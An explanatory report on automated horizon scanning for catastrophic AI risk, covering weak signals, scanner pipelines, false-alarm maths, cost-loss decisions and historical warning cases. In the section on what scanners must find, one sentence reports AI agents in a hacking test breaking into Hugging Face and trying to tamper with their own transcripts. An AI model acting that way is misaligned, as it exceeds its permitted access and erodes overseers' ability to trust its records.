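# Automated Horizon Scanning for Early Signs of Catastrophic Technology Risk

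## How automated horizon scanning works

Horizon scanning is the systematic search of many sources for early signs of new threats or opportunities. Health services use it to find medicines and devices before they reach the market. Conservation scientists scan every year for emerging threats to wildlife, and biosecurity agencies scan for outbreaks of plant and animal disease. People who scan by hand read journals, go to conferences and ask around. Software now does much of the gathering and sorting, and large language models (the programs behind chatbots, which can classify text as well as write it) can take over some of the judging. It is still an open question whether such scanners, alone or alongside expert judges, could detect a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a catastrophic misuse of AI before it surprises governments and the public.

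### Weak signals and strategic surprise

The ideas behind horizon scanning go back to the oil crisis of the 1970s, when a small group of producing countries cut output as a political weapon and a global recession followed. Even experts who had predicted higher oil prices did not foresee the embargo, according to *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding* (van Veen and Ortt, 2021). In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Igor Ansoff (1975) noted that most of the firms surprised by the crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems, although observers had blamed earlier corporate crises on the lack of them.

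A strategic surprise is an important development that decision-makers failed to prepare for, whether or not there were signs of it. The CIA (2016), in a guide for intelligence analysts, gives sudden wars, revolutions, genocides and economic calamities as examples, and calls anticipating them the analysts' hardest task. Sometimes there is no evidence that an outsider could have found, while in other cases somebody already had the evidence on file. A scanner can help only if evidence exists and somebody acts on what the scanner finds.

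Ansoff's remedy was to start responding while knowledge is still poor. A weak signal is an early, ambiguous piece of evidence of a change whose importance nobody has yet established. Uskali (2005), in *Paying Attention to Weak Signals*, sets out the five stages through which Ansoff thought such knowledge grows:

1. There is a sense of threat or opportunity.
2. Its source is known.
3. Its shape is concrete.
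4. The possible responses are clear.
5. The outcome of a response is predictable.

A manager who waits for the fifth stage will be certain but will probably have no time left. Uskali also says that Ansoff presented no research results to support the theory, and Holopainen and Toivonen add in *Weak signals* that the concept at first lacked an accurate definition.

The term "weak signal" later acquired too many definitions. Van Veen and Ortt collected 68 from four research fields and broke them into 30 keywords, 23 of which appeared in no more than a tenth of the definitions. After grouping the keywords statistically, they proposed that a signal is weak when it lies far from the perceiver's frame of reference, meaning what that person already knows and believes, so the same signal can be weak to one person and strong to another. In the 1980s, the internet was a strong signal to its inventors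 but a weak one to nearly everybody else. Similarly, a test result that is already well known inside an AI company can be a weak signal to a government ministry.

*Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of horizon scanning. Exploratory scanning searches a wide range of sources for the first signs of issues that nobody has listed yet. Issue-centred scanning gathers further signals that confirm or undermine an issue already on the list. The distinction matters for automation because software can search much more easily for something that has a name. Sudden AI progress and AI misuse are already on the list, so a scanner can begin with known benchmarks, companies and search terms. But the specific discovery or method of attack may not have a name yet, and finding it requires exploratory scanning.

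### From document to alert

Before any software runs, somebody has to decide what to scan for and on whose behalf. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) leaves that decision to people because it depends on value judgements. An automated pipeline then typically collects documents, filters them, groups duplicates, scores what is left, passes the best candidates to human reviewers and sends out an alert, though the order varies. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes two open-source tools from a British health-scanning centre. SCANAR gathers news articles, and AIDOC sorts documents by likely relevance.

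An invented example shows where scanning can go wrong. Two graduate students post a nine-page preprint (a paper that no journal has reviewed) on replay schedules for small language models. According to the abstract, the method makes training slightly more stable. But a table on page seven shows that it also reaches the usual test score with a tenth of the usual computation, and that the saving grows with the size of the model. If this held for the largest models, it would be very important.

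The preprint first has to enter the collection. SCANAR sends each search query in a file to Google News and stores the results, at most 100 per query. Other scanners crawl chosen websites or download patents and papers. According to Wintle and colleagues, online collection misses material because nobody has posted it yet, because it sits behind a paywall or on an internal network, or because the searcher did not know the right keywords. Keywords are the problem here, since a query for "AI breakthrough" will not match a paper on replay schedules, and a query broad enough to match it will also return thousands of routine training papers. The International Biosecurity Intelligence System (IBIS), which the Australian government has used since 2006, partly avoids this problem by searching for blunt terms such as "outbreak" and "dead", but AI research has no equally blunt terms for signs of danger.

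Once a scanning system has collected documents, it has to filter them down to a number that people can read. One filter, AIDOC, starts from a few documents that an analyst has marked as relevant. It converts every text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and ranks the documents by how close their vectors are to those of the marked ones. The analyst then labels more documents, and the program sorts again. The amount of reading this saves varies widely between document sets. In a set of research papers on fluoride, Schmidt and colleagues had to go through 24% of the sorted list, on average, to reach the last relevant paper. In a set of news articles on quantum technologies, they had to go through 99%, so sorting saved almost no work compared with reading in random order.

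A filter of this kind also promotes documents that resemble past finds, so it may push the weakest signals down the list if weak signals lie far from what the perceiver already knows. This concern is speculative, because distance between vectors is not the same as distance from a person's frame of reference.

Filters can also miss signals when they process only part of a long text. Schmidt and colleagues cut long news texts to 2,000 characters before sorting them. Uskali read 87 stories from one day's issue of a Finnish business newspaper and found weak signals mainly at the end of stories. That is a tiny sample with a single reader, but the preprint has the same problem, because its important table is on page seven and the filter processes only the abstract.

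Grouping duplicates can cause a scanner to miss the preprint. SCANAR matches articles by title and web address, keeps one entry, and counts how many queries returned it. It uses this count in the ranking because an article that answers several queries is assumed to be more relevant. This favours articles that many queries find, which puts the preprint at a disadvantage because only one query found it. A scanner can also miss an update. In March the students upload a revised version with results from a much larger model, but the title and address stay the same, so a scanner that matches on those alone adds the new version to an entry that a reviewer dismissed in January.

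Scoring assigns a number to how new or how dangerous an item is. In one experimental version of AIDOC, a language model outputs yes or no to whether a document meets the analyst's criteria, and the program adds one point for a yes. Other software looks for signs of emergence in a document's wording. Wintle and colleagues mention excited language about a new idea and the spread of acronyms, which suggests that a research community has begun to accept the idea. The students' paper contains neither excited language nor a new acronym. A language model given only the abstract would probably output no. With the full paper and a pointed question about computing costs, it might well output yes, so the score depends heavily on the prompt and on how much of the text is included.

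The preprint may still reach a human reviewer, but near the bottom of the day's list, and the reviewer may stop before getting there. If the reviewer does read it, the size of the claim counts against it, because a striking anomaly often makes people doubt the data, as Miles and colleagues observe. *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) explains the three filters that, on Ansoff's account, a signal must pass through inside an organisation. The surveillance filter consists of the methods for gathering and analysing information. The mentality filter, which is the obstacle here, is the set of beliefs against which people judge what those methods bring in. Van Veen and Ortt give Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, as an example of a signal lost in interpretation. Ballmer saw a video of the iPhone launch and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient,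 unaware of the subscription model that would make it popular.

The last of Ansoff's three filters, the power filter, affects how people respond to an alert. Managers who stand to lose importance from a change tend to ignore or delay news of it. Willing readers also have limited attention, and Wintle and colleagues suggest that a busy policy-maker may be able to take in only 15 to 20 half-page summaries. Alerts do sometimes lead to action. For example, IBIS picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Further investigation showed that bankrupt oyster businesses were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began to decontaminate all such equipment on arrival.

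Losses compound across the six steps. If each step keeps 90% of the real signals that reach it, only 53% get through all six. A good test result for the filter alone is therefore weak evidence of how well the whole system works.

### What the scanner has to find

One target is discontinuous AI progress, meaning a jump or lasting change of pace well outside the earlier trend. The extreme case is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of advances into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half after full automation, if research keeps yielding progress at the rates seen in past data and no other bottleneck appears. Each quarterly scanning report would then have to cover about two and a half years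 of progress at today's pace.

The other target is catastrophic misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm on a very large scale, for instance through a biological attack or a cyberattack.

These leave different traces. Progress shows up in papers, in scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and in purchases of computing hardware. Much of this data is public and comes in series that an analyst can plot and check for a change in trend. But the most informative figures are held by companies, which use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that the share of the company's research and development work that AI did on its own, with people overseeing it only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting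 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies a lack of real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains, and proposes that companies track measures such as the number and length of experiments that AI agents run. The students' preprint is an easy case in this respect, because they wanted people to read it.

People who misuse AI try to avoid notice. Evidence of misuse comes from incident reports, account logs at AI companies, and the findings of police and security firms. Logs can reveal preparation, but they are private, and a police report may become public only after an attempt has failed or succeeded. Unlike tracking AI capabilities, detecting misuse means finding a few dangerous cases among a great many innocent ones, and there may be no trend to plot. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require AI developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware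 stockpiles, and that governments protect employees who blow the whistle. These measures would help with tracking both capabilities and misuse, though they depend on honest reports and intact records. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and then attempted to tamper with their own transcripts. Although this was not misuse by a person, it shows that logs can also be a target.

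### Measuring accuracy

Most measures of a scanner's accuracy can be calculated from one small table. In this invented example, a scanner has processed 100 items, 20 of which are real signals.

| | Real signal | Not a real signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 16 (true positives) | 8 (false alarms) |
| **Not flagged** | 4 (misses) | 72 (true negatives) |

Suppose a scanner reviews 100 items, 20 of them real signals and 80 harmless, and flags 16 of the real signals and 8 of the harmless items. Its recall, the share of real signals it flags, is 16 of 20, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of harmless items it leaves unflagged, is 72 of 80, or 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are real signals, is 16 of 24, or 67%. Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value." Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of real signals among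 all items, and falls steeply when real signals are very rare.

A scanner that flags more items catches more real signals but also raises more false alarms, so recall rises as specificity falls. Schmidt and colleagues ran the basic version of AIDOC on 16 sets of documents and measured specificity at the point where the tool had found 95% of the relevant items. Specificity averaged 51% and ranged from 5% for the quantum news to 95% for the fluoride papers. They could measure this only because an analyst had already labelled every document. Recall can't be known in a live scan because nobody knows how many real signals the scanner has missed.

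Lead time is the interval from an alert to the event, or to the point when the event is generally recognised. If a scanner flags a preprint in January, a company uses the method in a new model in June and the press notices in November, the lead time is five months by the first definition and ten by the second.

Some scanners and most forecasters give probabilities instead of flags, and their accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who never warns of a rare catastrophe can still score well. If the event occurs in one period out of 100, always answering 0% scores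 0.01.

No single kind of evidence supplies all these numbers for AI. Theory can show how accurate a scanner would need to be for its alerts to be worth acting on. Historical cases can show whether signs existed before a disaster and who ignored them, but hindsight makes signs look clearer than they were, and such cases rarely include a count of similar signs that led nowhere. Backtests, which give a method only data from before a certain date and compare its output with what followed, can measure recall, precision and lead time together. Backtests of language models need special care because a model may have learned the outcome in training. Checks on expert panels after some years show which of the listed issues grew, but seldom which important ones the panel missed. Systems in daily use show the workload and the false alarms, but most of their misses go unnoticed. Misuse records cover only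 people who were caught. Measurements of AI progress can establish that a trend has broken, but usually only after several more data points. Experiments can test whether people act differently when they receive an accurate alert.

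## Why rare disasters produce many false alarms

When real signals are rare, most alerts from even a very accurate scanner are false alarms. The scanner makes few mistakes per thousand items, but it processes so many harmless items that its mistakes outnumber the real signals. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the resulting precision:

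precision = rp / (rp + (1 − s)(1 − p))

Here r is recall, s is specificity and p is the base rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all items that are real and flagged. The bottom is that share plus the share that are harmless but flagged.

### One precursor among 520,000 items

Suppose a scanner collects 10,000 items a week, or 520,000 a year, and one of the year's items is a true precursor of a disaster. The scanner has an 80% chance of flagging the precursor (its recall). Its specificity is 99.9%, far higher than AIDOC averaged in its tests, so it wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, or about 520 a year. Its precision is 0.8 divided by 520.8, or about 0.15%, which means roughly one alert in 650 is real.

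Computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which are traces of two break-ins. A detector that flagged all 20 but also flagged one harmless record in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it would have to flag no more than one harmless record in 100,000. Missing some of the break-in records would matter much less. At that lower error rate, 58% of the alarms would still be real even if the detector caught only 70% of the break-in records.

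The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a scanner is to flag a real signal than a harmless item. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculated how high this ratio must be for the risk-assessment tools that American courts use to label some defendants as likely to commit violence before trial. If 3% of defendants would do so, the ratio must be at least 32 for the label to be right half the time. Existing tools have ratios of about 2 to 6, according to published evidence. The invented scanner's ratio of 800 is far higher than the court tools need, but the scanner would need about 520,000 for its flags to be right half the time. Adjusting the scores to match observed frequencies does not help, because the items stay in the same order.

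Pollanen adds that such tools can look better than they are when evaluators test them on more common outcomes, such as any new arrest. An AI scanner could likewise look better than it is if evaluators tested it on "notable papers", which are far more common than precursors of a catastrophe. Closer surveillance can also lower precision. In Pollanen's simplified model, heavily policed people who would not offend accumulate more of the records that count as risk factors. If an AI company watched biologists' accounts especially closely, it might similarly record more suspicious-looking queries from harmless biologists.

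### Adding a human reviewer

One analyst can manage ten alerts a week. If the analyst recognises 90% of real precursors and correctly dismisses 98% of false alarms, about 10 false alarms a year remain and precision rises to about 6.5%, or one real alert in 15. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for tropical diseases, gives the general formulas for combining two stages. The combined recall is the product of the two recalls, here 72%. The combined specificity is the first specificity plus the second specificity multiplied by the first stage's false-positive rate, here 99.998%. Review makes the alerts about 40 times more precise and lowers recall by eight percentage points. The gain is worth the loss, although precision is still low, as it was in a British accuracy study of health-technology scanning.

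The calculation assumes that the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this assumption can matter, using data from patients who took the same bowel-cancer test twice. The first test wrongly gave a positive result for 129 patients without cancer. If the errors had been unrelated, the second test would have been wrong for about 11 of them, but it was wrong for 63. If the analyst let through the same share of the filter's false alarms, about 250 would remain each year and precision would be under 0.3%.

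Repeating an identical test is an extreme case, and *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends following a positive result with a different kind of test where one exists. If the filter had processed only the abstract of the students' preprint on replay schedules, the analyst would need to read the full paper. Even then, an analyst who reads only flagged items cannot find a precursor that the filter did not flag.

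People also judge less independently of software when they know what it has flagged. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI assistance. At spots the software had wrongly marked, the least experienced radiologists were certain nothing was there in 63% of cases when they worked alone, but in only 23% when they could see the mark. The very experienced radiologists did not change their ratings, which is reassuring, but there were only three of them. In a larger mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions from a simulated AI system cut the share of correct ratings from 82% to 46% even among very experienced readers.

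A panel of language models cannot easily replace the analyst, because the models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Together, the nine models gave about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Newer models outperform those on the panel, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem.

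Reviewers can't catch a precursor that the scanner never collects. Suppose half of all precursors leave no trace in the scanner's sources, because a company keeps its results internal or an attacker prepares in private. Overall recall then falls from 72% to 36%, while false alarms stay at about 10 a year. A test on documents the scanner had already collected would still show 72% recall. The absence of an alert is also weak reassurance. As Axelsson points out, nearly every unflagged item is harmless even if the detector is poor, because nearly every item is harmless.

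### Moving the threshold

Most scanners give each item a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, treats the scores of real and harmless items as two overlapping distributions. Wherever the threshold lies in the overlap, it cuts off some real signals and lets some harmless items through. The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots recall against the share of harmless items flagged, with one point for each possible threshold. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the invented filter has these three points on its curve, before any human review:

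| Threshold | Recall | False alarms a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 22 | 2.2% |
| As in the example | 80% | 520 | 0.15% |
| Low | 95% | 5,800 | 0.02% |

Between the middle and bottom rows, each extra percentage point of recall costs about 350 more false alarms a year.

Real data from financial markets show a similar trade-off. In *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), researchers set a model's threshold to allow half, one or two false alerts a year for each security. The model caught 11.5%, 24.1% and 42.5% of the episodes it was meant to predict, respectively, with typical lead times of 5.4, 5.9 and 6.5 trading days. Even with plenty of past episodes to work from, the actual number of false alerts differed from the target, and at the loosest setting it was 1.64 a year instead of two.

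Developers often summarise the whole ROC curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real signal scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. The invented filter would have an area of 0.997 out of 1, despite a precision of 0.15%. As *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes, the base rate changes precision but does not affect ROC summaries such as this area. A government therefore cannot tell from a high area what share of its alerts would be real.

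### When an alert is worth acting on

The best threshold depends on the cost of acting and the loss from being unprepared. Weather forecasters have a simple model for this. Precautions cost C whether or not the event happens. Without them, the event causes a loss L, so if its probability is p, the expected loss is pL. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than pL, or when p is greater than C/L. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking once the probability exceeds 10%. If the precaution would prevent only part of the damage, L should include only that part.

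For a scanner's alerts, the relevant probability is their precision. Suppose the disaster would cause a billion dollars of damage, and a government can choose from three responses with these invented costs and benefits:

| Response | Cost | Loss averted if the alert is real | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the reported experiment | $50,000 | $100 million | 0.05% |
| Restrict access to an AI service | $5 million | $300 million | 1.7% |
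| Shut down a whole class of AI systems | $200 million | $900 million | 22% |

An unreviewed alert has a 0.15% chance of being real, which justifies only repeating the experiment. A reviewed alert has a 6.5% chance, which also justifies restricting access. Neither justifies a shutdown. But these smaller responses can produce evidence as well as protection. If a real signal is ten times as likely as a false alarm to appear again when the experiment is repeated, a reviewed alert that does so has about a 41% chance of being real, and a shutdown becomes worthwhile. A government can therefore use a scanner that is usually wrong, provided it responds to each alert with only the next step that the probability justifies.

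Aid agencies already work this way with floods. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, by Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, describes a Uganda Red Cross pilot that chose a separate forecast trigger for each action, based partly on how willing people were to take that action "in vain".

Frequent false alarms may also make people less willing to respond, a possibility that experimenters have tested. Roulston and Smith (2004) added falling compliance to the weather model and found that the best threshold for issuing a warning can then lie above C/L. This applies mainly to public warnings and costly orders. An analyst can quietly repeat an experiment without reducing public trust much.

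Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculates that under this rule the number of warnings per event must stay below recall divided by C/L. With a recall of 72% and a response that costs a tenth of the loss, the limit is about seven warnings per disaster, but the invented scanner issues about 11 even after review. Forecasts also tend to catch a smaller share of more extreme events. Stephenson concludes that for the very rarest events, warnings reduce average losses only if forecasters issue them much less often than the events occur.

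But average losses may be the wrong target for a government that mainly wants to avoid ruin. Stephenson also calculates how to limit the worst outcomes, using a hazard that occurs on one day in 30 and a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses are lowest when the system issues a warning on 8% of harmless days, but minimizing the loss exceeded in only one month in 100 requires warnings on 23% of them, so a government that fears extreme losses has good reason to accept more false alarms.

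### Enormous losses and limited budgets

If a catastrophe might kill millions of people, the loss is so large that C/L is almost zero, and the rule seems to justify acting on every alert.

Suppose the loss is $100 trillion, about a year's output of the world economy, and each response costs $50 million. The government should then respond whenever the probability that an item is a precursor exceeds one in two million. Every alert exceeds that threshold, reviewed or not, and so does any item picked at random from the collection, because one in 520,000 is a precursor. The government would have no use for a scanner and would respond to all 520,000 items, at a cost of $26 trillion a year.

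The rule goes wrong here because it treats each response as a small expense that leaves everything else unchanged. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example in which the expense is large. Two catastrophes will certainly happen unless society prevents them, and each would halve future consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent either one, and prevention costs 35%, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Yet society does best by preventing only one. Paying for the first leaves society poorer, and preventing the second is then worth only 33% of what remains, less than the 35% it costs.

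Their example concerns whole programmes of prevention, but the point also applies to alerts. With a limited budget, a government has to rank alerts by how much loss each dollar is likely to avert. With $500 million a year, it could afford ten of the $50 million responses. Spending them on reviewed alerts would give it about a 65% chance of responding to the real precursor, compared with 1.5% if it chose unreviewed alerts at random. Enormous stakes justify tolerating many more false alarms than a business would accept and paying for cheap checks on a great many items, but they don't justify an expensive response to every one.

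### Events that have never happened

These calculations need a base rate and a recall, which designers normally estimate from past events, but a catastrophe that has never happened provides no cases to count. A record with no events can only set an upper limit on the event's probability. By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. This is the probability at which n trials would still have a 5% chance of producing no events, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons whose patients had not yet suffered a particular complication.

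Suppose 48 months pass without a catastrophic misuse of AI. The upper limit on the risk is then about 6% a month, or roughly an even chance every year. The same record is also compatible with a risk of one in a million, and the cost-loss rule would lead to very different decisions in the two cases. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every month, which is unlikely while AI capabilities are changing quickly.

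*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit, though it may seem prudent, can lead to bad decisions later. A government that used it for every disaster that has never happened would overspend on many of them and soon run out of money. The paper instead recommends an estimate that draws on all the available information and keeps its full range of uncertainty.

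Specificity is easier to measure because harmless items are plentiful, but the tests must be very large. A scanner that raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless items could still have a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the rate that produced 520 false alarms a year in the example. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) shows how much a single error can change the estimated precision of a screening test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test gives no false positives in 13,000 healthy people, its precision appears to be 100%, but one false positive would cut that estimate to 4.9%.

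Recall is much harder to measure because only real cases count towards it. In the bowel-cancer data, the first test detected nine of the ten cancers, so the 95% interval for its recall ran from 56% to nearly 100%. An unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases, so nobody can measure the recall of a given threshold.

Near misses, such as a foiled attack or a dangerous experiment stopped in time, can fill part of this gap. Designers can use them to check whether a scanner detects the early steps and how much lead time it gives. But near misses do not show how often such steps end in disaster. After 60 near misses and no disaster, by the rule of three, the chance that the next one will be catastrophic could still be as high as 5%. Near misses are also a biased sample because somebody noticed every one, so a threshold that works well on them may work badly on an attack that nobody notices in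 time.

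## Historical cases of warning signs seen and missed

After a surprise, investigators can use files and interviews to learn which signs existed beforehand, who held them and what else they could have meant. The four cases below differ in how much of the evidence an automated scanner could have reached. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, most of the useful evidence was secret. In 1942 a Soviet physicist inferred a secret bomb project from public journals. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons for years, until an accident exposed part of the work. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published its methods months before they shocked investors.

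### Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft and submarines attacked the American fleet in Hawaii. The attack was a complete surprise, even though American codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) explains the failure with two terms from communications engineering. Signals are evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had enough relevant material but also "a plethora" of irrelevant material (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski 2009).

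The signals before the attack on Pearl Harbor included decrypted messages known as MAGIC, reports from Japanese spies, radio traffic and press coverage of worsening relations. According to the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, no person or agency had all the signals at once. Only a few key people saw the MAGIC messages, and only briefly. Each assumed the others would interpret them the same way. Officials could list the British and Dutch territories that Japan might attack, but none of the last-minute estimates included Pearl Harbor.

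Much of the evidence before Pearl Harbor supported other conclusions. The History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* mentions intelligence that pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Alerts on 17 June, 25 July and 16 October 1941 had also passed without an attack.

One warning sign was the radio silence of the Japanese aircraft carriers. American listening stations picked up the last signals they attributed to the carriers on 26 November 1941, and naval intelligence took the silence to mean that the carriers were in their home ports. But a fleet crossing the ocean in secret would also keep silent, and two commanders in Hawaii had warned in March that a fast raiding force might arrive without any notice from intelligence.

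Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, calculated what a careful analyst could have inferred from that silence. They used documents of the time to assign a starting probability to each of six targets, including 85.5% for Manila Bay in the Philippines and 9.5% for Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is. They assumed that silence was 80% likely if the carriers were at home or in the open ocean, 50% likely if they were near a target, and 20% likely if they were off China or among certain Japanese-held islands. Every 12 hours, the model used Bayes' rule to update the carriers' probable position and target, projected their movements, and compared the expected loss from issuing an alert now with that from waiting.

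Even on 6 December, the model's estimate of the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was only 2.5%. It still recommended an alert on 2 December, five days before the attack, because Blum and Paté-Cornell had set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a strike without warning. The model applies the cost-loss rule, with the added option of waiting for more evidence.

The result depends heavily on choices that Blum and Paté-Cornell made knowing the outcome. They found no record of how commanders weighed the consequences, so they relied on their own sense of history. The Army's July 1941 list of likely Japanese objectives did not mention Hawaii. They added Oahu because they read official warnings of "unpredictable" Japanese action as a hint at the Pacific Fleet. That reading is reasonable, but without it the model could never have issued the alert, because it includes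 only attacks that someone has entered in advance.

Before Pearl Harbor, a scanner restricted to public sources would have found plenty of evidence that war was near but nothing about where the Japanese carriers were. A scanner with access to every intercept could have put all the signals in front of a single analyst, which nobody did in 1941. It would also have delivered all the noise, and the officials who closely guarded MAGIC, the decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages, would have had to give the scanner access to them.

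### Flyorov and the missing physics papers

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred from a lack of published research alone that England, the United States and Germany were working on an atomic bomb. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Two years later, while serving in the armed forces, he looked through foreign journals for new work on fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in the three countries had published anything on it for two years. He wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

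Research can also stop appearing in journals for reasons other than secrecy. The war had moved many physicists to radar and other urgent work. Another sign that reportedly persuaded Soviet scientists was the lack of an American response to the 1940 discovery, but Ptak points out that Americans had a different reason to ignore a Soviet paper, since Stalin had signed a pact with Hitler the year before. The lack of publications also did not show how far a project had advanced, since it was the same for the American project, which produced a bomb in 1945, and the German one, which never came close.

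The Soviet leadership probably did not depend on Flyorov's famous letter. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* had already proposed military work on atomic energy in February 1941, based on research papers that had mostly appeared abroad. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, dates the first intelligence on British and American bomb work to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. An anonymous article in Military Review dates the leadership's knowledge to autumn 1941 at the latest and the first decree on uranium to 28 September 1942. An archive's summary of a letter by Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, credits both the scientists and the spies with prompting Stalin. Flyorov's inference still matters for horizon scanning because he used open sources to reach the same conclusion as the spies.

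Software could easily detect such a gap if it were set up to count papers by topic. Suppose papers on a topic appear at random, averaging three a month. The chance of none in a given two-month period is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, so a scanner following 10,000 such topics would find no papers on about 25 of them by chance. A two-year gap would be practically impossible by chance, so it would mean that something had changed.

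Papers on a subject may stop appearing because the work has become secret, but also because researchers have lost interest, renamed the subject or moved on to another. When Flyorov noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had stopped appearing, he could rule out the other explanations because he knew fission was too important for every physicist to have dropped it. The same method might apply to AI companies that stop publishing or hold back their models, but somebody would still have to judge why.

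### Sverdlovsk and the Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and violated it from the day it took effect in 1975. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the decision to expand the programme massively to the end of 1971. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some belonging to ministries and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

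In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city closed to foreigners. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet count as 96 cases and 66 deaths, though the true numbers are unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records. The form of the disease was a warning sign. Natural anthrax nearly always infects the skin, so cases in which people have inhaled the spores should raise suspicion, but foreign doctors could not examine the patients.

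*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how news of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk got out. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés briefly reported a major germ accident, without details. That month the CIA also had an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths, but considered a weapons accident only one possible explanation. Early in 1980 the newspaper named Sverdlovsk and anthrax. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepts from the previous spring. These showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defence minister. The government had held this evidence for months, but nobody had known to look for it.

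By March 1980 the American agencies saw a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. One of their arguments was again the absence of an announcement, since Soviet authorities usually announced natural epidemics. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but not that the evidence proved current production.

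Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, came to find this plausible. The American case rested mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living there at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Vets had also reported anthrax in animals before doctors reported it in people. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

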